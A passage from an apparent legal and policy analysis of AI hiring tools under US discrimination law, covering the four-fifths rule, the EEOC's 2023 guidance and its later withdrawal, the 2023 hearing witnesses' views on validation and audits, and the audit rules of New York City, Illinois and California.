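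Courts have long preferred formal statistical tests, and Webber and Gerleman read the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* as requiring only a statistically significant disparity. On that reading, a worker would not also have to prove that the gap is large.

AI vendors have cited the four-fifths rule to assure employers that their products comply with Title VII. A California bill proposed in 2020 would have protected any selection tool that passed the rule. Webber and Gerleman objected that this would let employers select a disadvantaged group at a rate up to 20% lower without further scrutiny. The bill would have protected the large employer in the worked example despite its shortfall of 500 people.

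The best reply is that significance tests, given enough data, can detect what Raghavan and Kim call "small, idiosyncratic biases that may not warrant legal action". If a tool selected 50% of one group and 49% of another, with 20,000 applicants in each, z would be 2.0 and the gap would count as statistically significant. Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, make a related argument about correlations. They would replace inflexible significance tests with flexible tests of reasonableness, because significance has little practical value in very large datasets.

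This reply justifies keeping some measure of the gap's size, but it gives little support for treating the four-fifths rule as a guarantee of safety. Webber and Gerleman are right that passing the rule should not end the inquiry. But dropping every measure of size would make large employers answer for trivial gaps, and small employers would get little warning of serious ones. An employer could report the ratio, the difference in percentage points, the number of people affected and the significance test together.

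### What the EEOC did next

The EEOC published *Select Issues* (2023), its technical assistance on adverse impact and AI, on May 18, less than four months after the hearing. The agency kept the four-fifths rule but warned employers not to rely on it. It also confirmed that an algorithm can be a selection procedure under the Uniform Guidelines when an employer uses it to make or inform employment decisions, as Dunleavy had argued in 2016.

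The agency gave an example in which an algorithm scores a personality test. Of 80 White applicants, 48 advance, compared with 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, and their ratio of 0.50 fails the four-fifths rule. A z-test on the same figures gives about 3.1, so in this case both methods indicate adverse impact.

The EEOC called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and said it might not accept a passing result as proof that a procedure is lawful. It suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on this rule or on a standard such as statistical significance. An employer could still be liable if the vendor's assurances were wrong. The agency also said that a procedure could have an adverse impact on people with a combination of characteristics, such as Asian women. The Pymetrics audit had not examined such combinations.

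The EEOC also answered part of Kim's request for guidance on less discriminatory models. It said employers developing a tool can generally take steps to reduce its adverse impact, and may be liable if they fail to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm they considered during development. It did not say how many alternatives they must look for. It encouraged employers to keep analyzing their practices after adopting a tool, but set no timetable.

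The document had little legal weight and did not bind the public. The chair approved it, and Littler's *EEOC Issues Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Employment Selection* noted that the full Commission does not vote on such documents. At the time, the commissioners were split two to two by party, which Littler thought had probably limited the agency's ability to make major policy changes.

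The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. On April 23, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability (Executive Order 14281).

An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims in court. Kim had told the EEOC that individual workers, rather than the agency, file the vast majority of employment discrimination suits. An employer that stops checking its tools because federal enforcement has weakened could still be sued, and judges would not have to accept a passing score on the four-fifths rule.

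The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), as part of the Uniform Guidelines. Whether employers keep the data needed to measure adverse impact matters more to them than the rule's future, and may depend on the recordkeeping changes the EEOC proposed in July 2026.

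## What validation, documentation and outside review did the 2023 witnesses want?

Comparing selection rates can reveal that a hiring tool favors one group, but an employer needs validation to show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The 2023 witnesses disagreed about what counts as proof and who should check the employer's work.

### SIOP's five requirements

Nancy Tippins, who shares Dunleavy's profession, explained how psychologists would judge an AI-based assessment. A SIOP task force had set out five requirements in 2022 to supplement the *Principles*. As Tippins described them:

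- What the assessment asks and how it scores the answers should clearly relate to the job.
- Scores should be fair and unbiased.
- Scores should be consistent, for instance when the same person takes the assessment twice.
- Scores should accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome.
- Developers should document each step and decision, from development to interpreting the scores, so that others can verify and audit the work.

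SIOP released a more detailed supplement on January 23, 2023, eight days before the hearing.

A correlation between test scores and job performance is important evidence for the first requirement, but it is not sufficient. Tippins said employers also need a job analysis. The Uniform Guidelines use job analysis mainly to justify the outcome that a test predicts, such as sales or turnover. The *Principles* also use it to decide which skills and abilities to measure. For a call center, a job analysis might show that staff need to explain bills clearly, and the employer could then check whether its test measures that skill. A model might find that users of a certain web browser stay longer in the job, but that correlation doesn't identify a skill the employer could check.

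AI tools often use hundreds or even thousands of inputs, none of them chosen to measure a specific skill. In a traditional validation study, experts can judge whether each part of a test reflects the work and look for questions that might disadvantage a group, such as one about leading a sports team. These reviews may not be feasible with hundreds of inputs, so developers mostly rely on statistical evidence. Tippins added that researchers had not widely studied how to check whether a complex algorithm predicts equally well for different groups.

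Employers traditionally revised a test when the job or the applicants changed, or when someone had compromised the test, but many AI platforms can update an algorithm whenever new data arrive. Two people applying for the same opening could therefore be scored by different versions, and validation evidence for the first version might not apply to the second.

Tippins wanted records that meet the Uniform Guidelines' existing requirements and also explain how developers chose the algorithm, built the model and turned it into an assessment. She wanted them to be "sufficient for computational reproducibility", meaning another analyst could repeat the calculations and get the same results. If a tool keeps changing, its developer would presumably have to save every version that scored an applicant.

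### How much evidence is enough

Pauline Kim, the law professor, also rejected correlation as a complete defense. She wanted employers to prove the "substantive validity" of their tools by showing that developers used accurate, representative and unbiased data, and that the model measures skills the job requires. That burden would give employers a reason to examine a vendor's product before using it.

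Scherer (2023), in *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age*, described two ways relying on correlation can go wrong. The first is that the data may leave out much of the job. A resume scanner for marketing specialists can learn which words appear on successful employees' resumes, but a resume reveals little about interpersonal skills.

Second, a model may learn traits unrelated to the work. Suppose a company trains a tool on its best software engineers, most of whom are white men. The tool may give higher scores for characteristics these men share, which would make its scores less accurate for other applicants. The women and nonwhite applicants it scores highly may also be the ones who most resemble the current engineers, not the most competent. DCI Consulting's summary of the hearing gives a panelist's example of a system that linked top performance to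 the name Jared and to playing high school lacrosse.

Scherer would accept a correlation if the employer could also explain why the inputs should predict ability to do the job. He based this on Title VII's requirement that a practice be job-related "for the position in question" and on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against general tests that had kept Black workers out of better jobs at a power plant. Venkatasubramanian wanted stricter proof, in the form of research showing that the data causally influence the outcome. Employers might struggle to show that even for ordinary criteria such as years of experience.

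Gary Friedman, the lawyer for employers, took a more permissive view. He said the Uniform Guidelines apply equally to aptitude tests and AI tools, and quoted their standard that a procedure be "predictive of or significantly correlated with" important elements of job performance. An employer could read this as permission to rely on correlation. Moore (2023) reported in *Testimony Presented to the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* that many advocates and scholars find the Guidelines unclear on this point. Tippins's view is especially important because SIOP's members build employment tests, and under their own standards a correlation is not enough.

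### Less discriminatory alternatives

Validation also matters at the last step of a disparate impact case, because judging whether another procedure would serve the employer equally well requires knowing how well each one predicts. Tippins pointed out that the results may be hard to compare, since psychologists usually report a correlation, while machine learning developers often report the average size of a model's errors. If one tool has a correlation of 0.3 with performance ratings and another misses those ratings by 0.4 points on average, an employer can't tell from these figures which is better. Tippins said that researchers need to agree on a way to convert such measures or validate algorithm scores with traditional statistics.

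Kim wanted designers to explore several models and document which has the least discriminatory effect. Kim said that choosing a more discriminatory model when a comparably effective alternative exists is arguably not consistent with business necessity. Applicants normally have to identify a less discriminatory alternative themselves. Kim's argument would help them because the existence of an alternative would weaken the employer's defense.

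A duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms would also fix a weakness in the EEOC's May 2023 guidance. The guidance warned developers about rejecting such algorithms after considering them, so a developer could avoid that risk by not considering any.

### Audits, notice and bans

ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology recommended the *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures*, which their organizations had published with other civil rights groups in December 2022. The standards would require an independent auditor to examine a selection procedure before an employer uses it and periodically afterward. The auditor would conduct a job analysis for each position, assess validity and the risk of discrimination, and look for less discriminatory methods.

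Under the standards, candidates would get a short description of the procedure and instructions for raising concerns or requesting an accommodation. Regulators and workers' advocates would get detailed audit summaries. The employer would keep full records in case of an investigation or lawsuit.

Some methods would be banned outright, including analysis of facial features, body language, emotional state, personality and tone of voice. Moore doubted that mouse clicks or a person's voice can reveal personality accurately. Even if they could, the software might give lower scores to people with accents or speech disabilities. Tippins, by contrast, would let employers score faces and voices in video interviews if they could show that these characteristics were job-related, and she mentioned personality questionnaires without objecting to them. A ban is easier to enforce, but it could exclude a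 procedure that an employer has properly validated.

Scherer also wanted vendors and employers to share liability for discrimination, and candidates to have the right to request human review. Moore urged the EEOC to investigate hiring technology proactively, because applicants often do not know how a tool affected them and so cannot complain.

*Testimony of Alex C. Engler* proposed that the EEOC do some of the testing itself by hiring data scientists and algorithm auditors, acquiring AI employment systems, and evaluating them to improve public knowledge. Engler's model was a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, that tests facial recognition software and publishes the results. Hiring tools would be harder to test this way because the EEOC would face the data costs that Raghavan described. Engler did not expect an effective, independent audit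 market to develop without government enforcement.

### The case for voluntary standards

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce preferred voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to new regulation. He argued that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules and that existing discrimination law already covers many uses of AI. He advised against requiring third-party audits in every case, because auditors had no common standards or certification and employers could not be sure an audit was reliable. He also opposed forcing companies to reveal how their systems work, since applicants could game them and competitors could benefit, and he thought summaries would be enough.

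His point about auditors was fair, but it could equally support certifying them. In its summary of the hearing, DCI Consulting reported that various panelists wanted the EEOC to certify auditors. The firm did not give Dunleavy's opinion.

Crenshaw also wanted regulators to compare AI with the human decisions it would replace. The witnesses cited mixed evidence on how the two compare. Friedman described a study by Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School in which an algorithm screened software engineers. Candidates picked by the algorithm but not by a human were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer, and the algorithm increased hiring of women and racial minorities, among others. Moore cited a study in which a standard AI tool selected 50% fewer Black applicants than human screeners did. These results concern particular tools, so an employer would still need to test its own.

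Friedman supported both self-audits and outside audits, but warned that publishing the results might discourage employers from using AI. He also wanted the law to give employers room to find and correct problems, and pointed to a Massachusetts equal pay law as a model. That law gives employers a defense if they have reviewed their pay practices in good faith and made reasonable progress in closing gaps.

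Kim warned against accepting procedural checklists as evidence of compliance. Research on sexual harassment policies had found that many firms adopted procedures that signaled good faith without addressing the causes of harassment. The Massachusetts law calls for progress as well as a review, which partly answers this concern. It is harder to answer Kim's other objection, that today's best practice may later prove harmful and a legal defense built around it would still protect the employer.

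### How Dunleavy's 2016 testimony compares

The table compares Dunleavy's written testimony from 2016 with the 2023 statements.

| Witness | Are the Uniform Guidelines enough? | What counts as validity evidence? | Who sees the records? | Who does the checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunleavy (2016) | AI tools seem to fit them, with complications | Traditional concepts "may apply" | Said nothing | Employers should consider the evidence; said nothing about outside auditors |
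| Tippins | Largely sound, but the *Principles* go further | Statistical evidence supported by job analysis | People verifying or auditing the tool | Did not specify |
| Kim | No, they do not address some AI problems | Proof of sound data and job-relevant measures | Wanted employers to be more open about design, data and effects | Employers, with more auditing capacity at the EEOC |
| Moore and Scherer | No, they are outdated | Correlation plus an explanation | Candidates, advocates and regulators, in different detail | Independent auditors and the EEOC |
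| Friedman | They apply equally to AI | Prediction of, or correlation with, important parts of job performance | Applicants should get general notice | Employers or outside auditors |
| Crenshaw | Did not discuss them; existing law applies | Said nothing | The public, through summaries | Companies, using voluntary standards |

Dunleavy was closest to Tippins and Friedman on the Uniform Guidelines. All three would apply established methods to new tools, though Dunleavy expressed more doubt than Friedman about how well this would work. The two technical complications Dunleavy raised, unclear measurement and changing algorithms, were also among Tippins's main concerns seven years later. Dunleavy's position in the later dispute over public records and mandatory audits is not clear from the 2016 testimony.

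### New York City's audit law

New York City had already passed a law requiring outside audits of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists employers' main duties under the law. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use an AI hiring tool, what the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

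The required audit is much narrower than the one Moore and Scherer wanted. The auditor reports selection rates and their ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would therefore publish figures about the top half. The law sets no passing result, and the audit measures adverse impact but not validity. For this reason, *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, calls it a "disparate impact audit" instead of a bias audit.

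Few employers appear to have published an audit. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

The low number does not prove that employers are breaking the law, because some of that software may fall outside it. Fisher Phillips notes in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers are exempt if human managers play the predominant role in decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether that is the case. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law.

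Gerchick and colleagues found that missing demographic data in the published audits could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women, and 20 of 100 people who did not state their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.90. If everyone in the last group were a woman, the rate for women would be 65 of 200, or 32.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.65.

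### Enforcement in the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing the first two years. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department responsible for the law. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

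Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised better complaint handling and closer reviews of audits, but declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. That leaves much of the work of finding violations to applicants, who often can't tell when an employer has used a tool. The city's experience supports Engler's argument that audits need active enforcement.

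Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had more money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, was focusing on algorithmic decisions among other issues. The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated employment tools.

### State rules

States have mostly chosen other approaches. Friedman described two laws already in place before the hearing. Illinois required employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews to applicants and get their consent. Employers that relied only on that analysis to choose whom to interview in person also had to report data on race and ethnicity. Maryland required consent for facial recognition during interviews.

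Illinois later expanded its rules. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, or from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also give notice when they use AI in hiring.

California regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in discrimination cases, along with the quality of the testing and the employer's response to the results. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, July 2026) described employers' obligations in the state as increasingly complex. Neither the California regulations nor the 2026 Illinois rules require an independent audit like New York City's.
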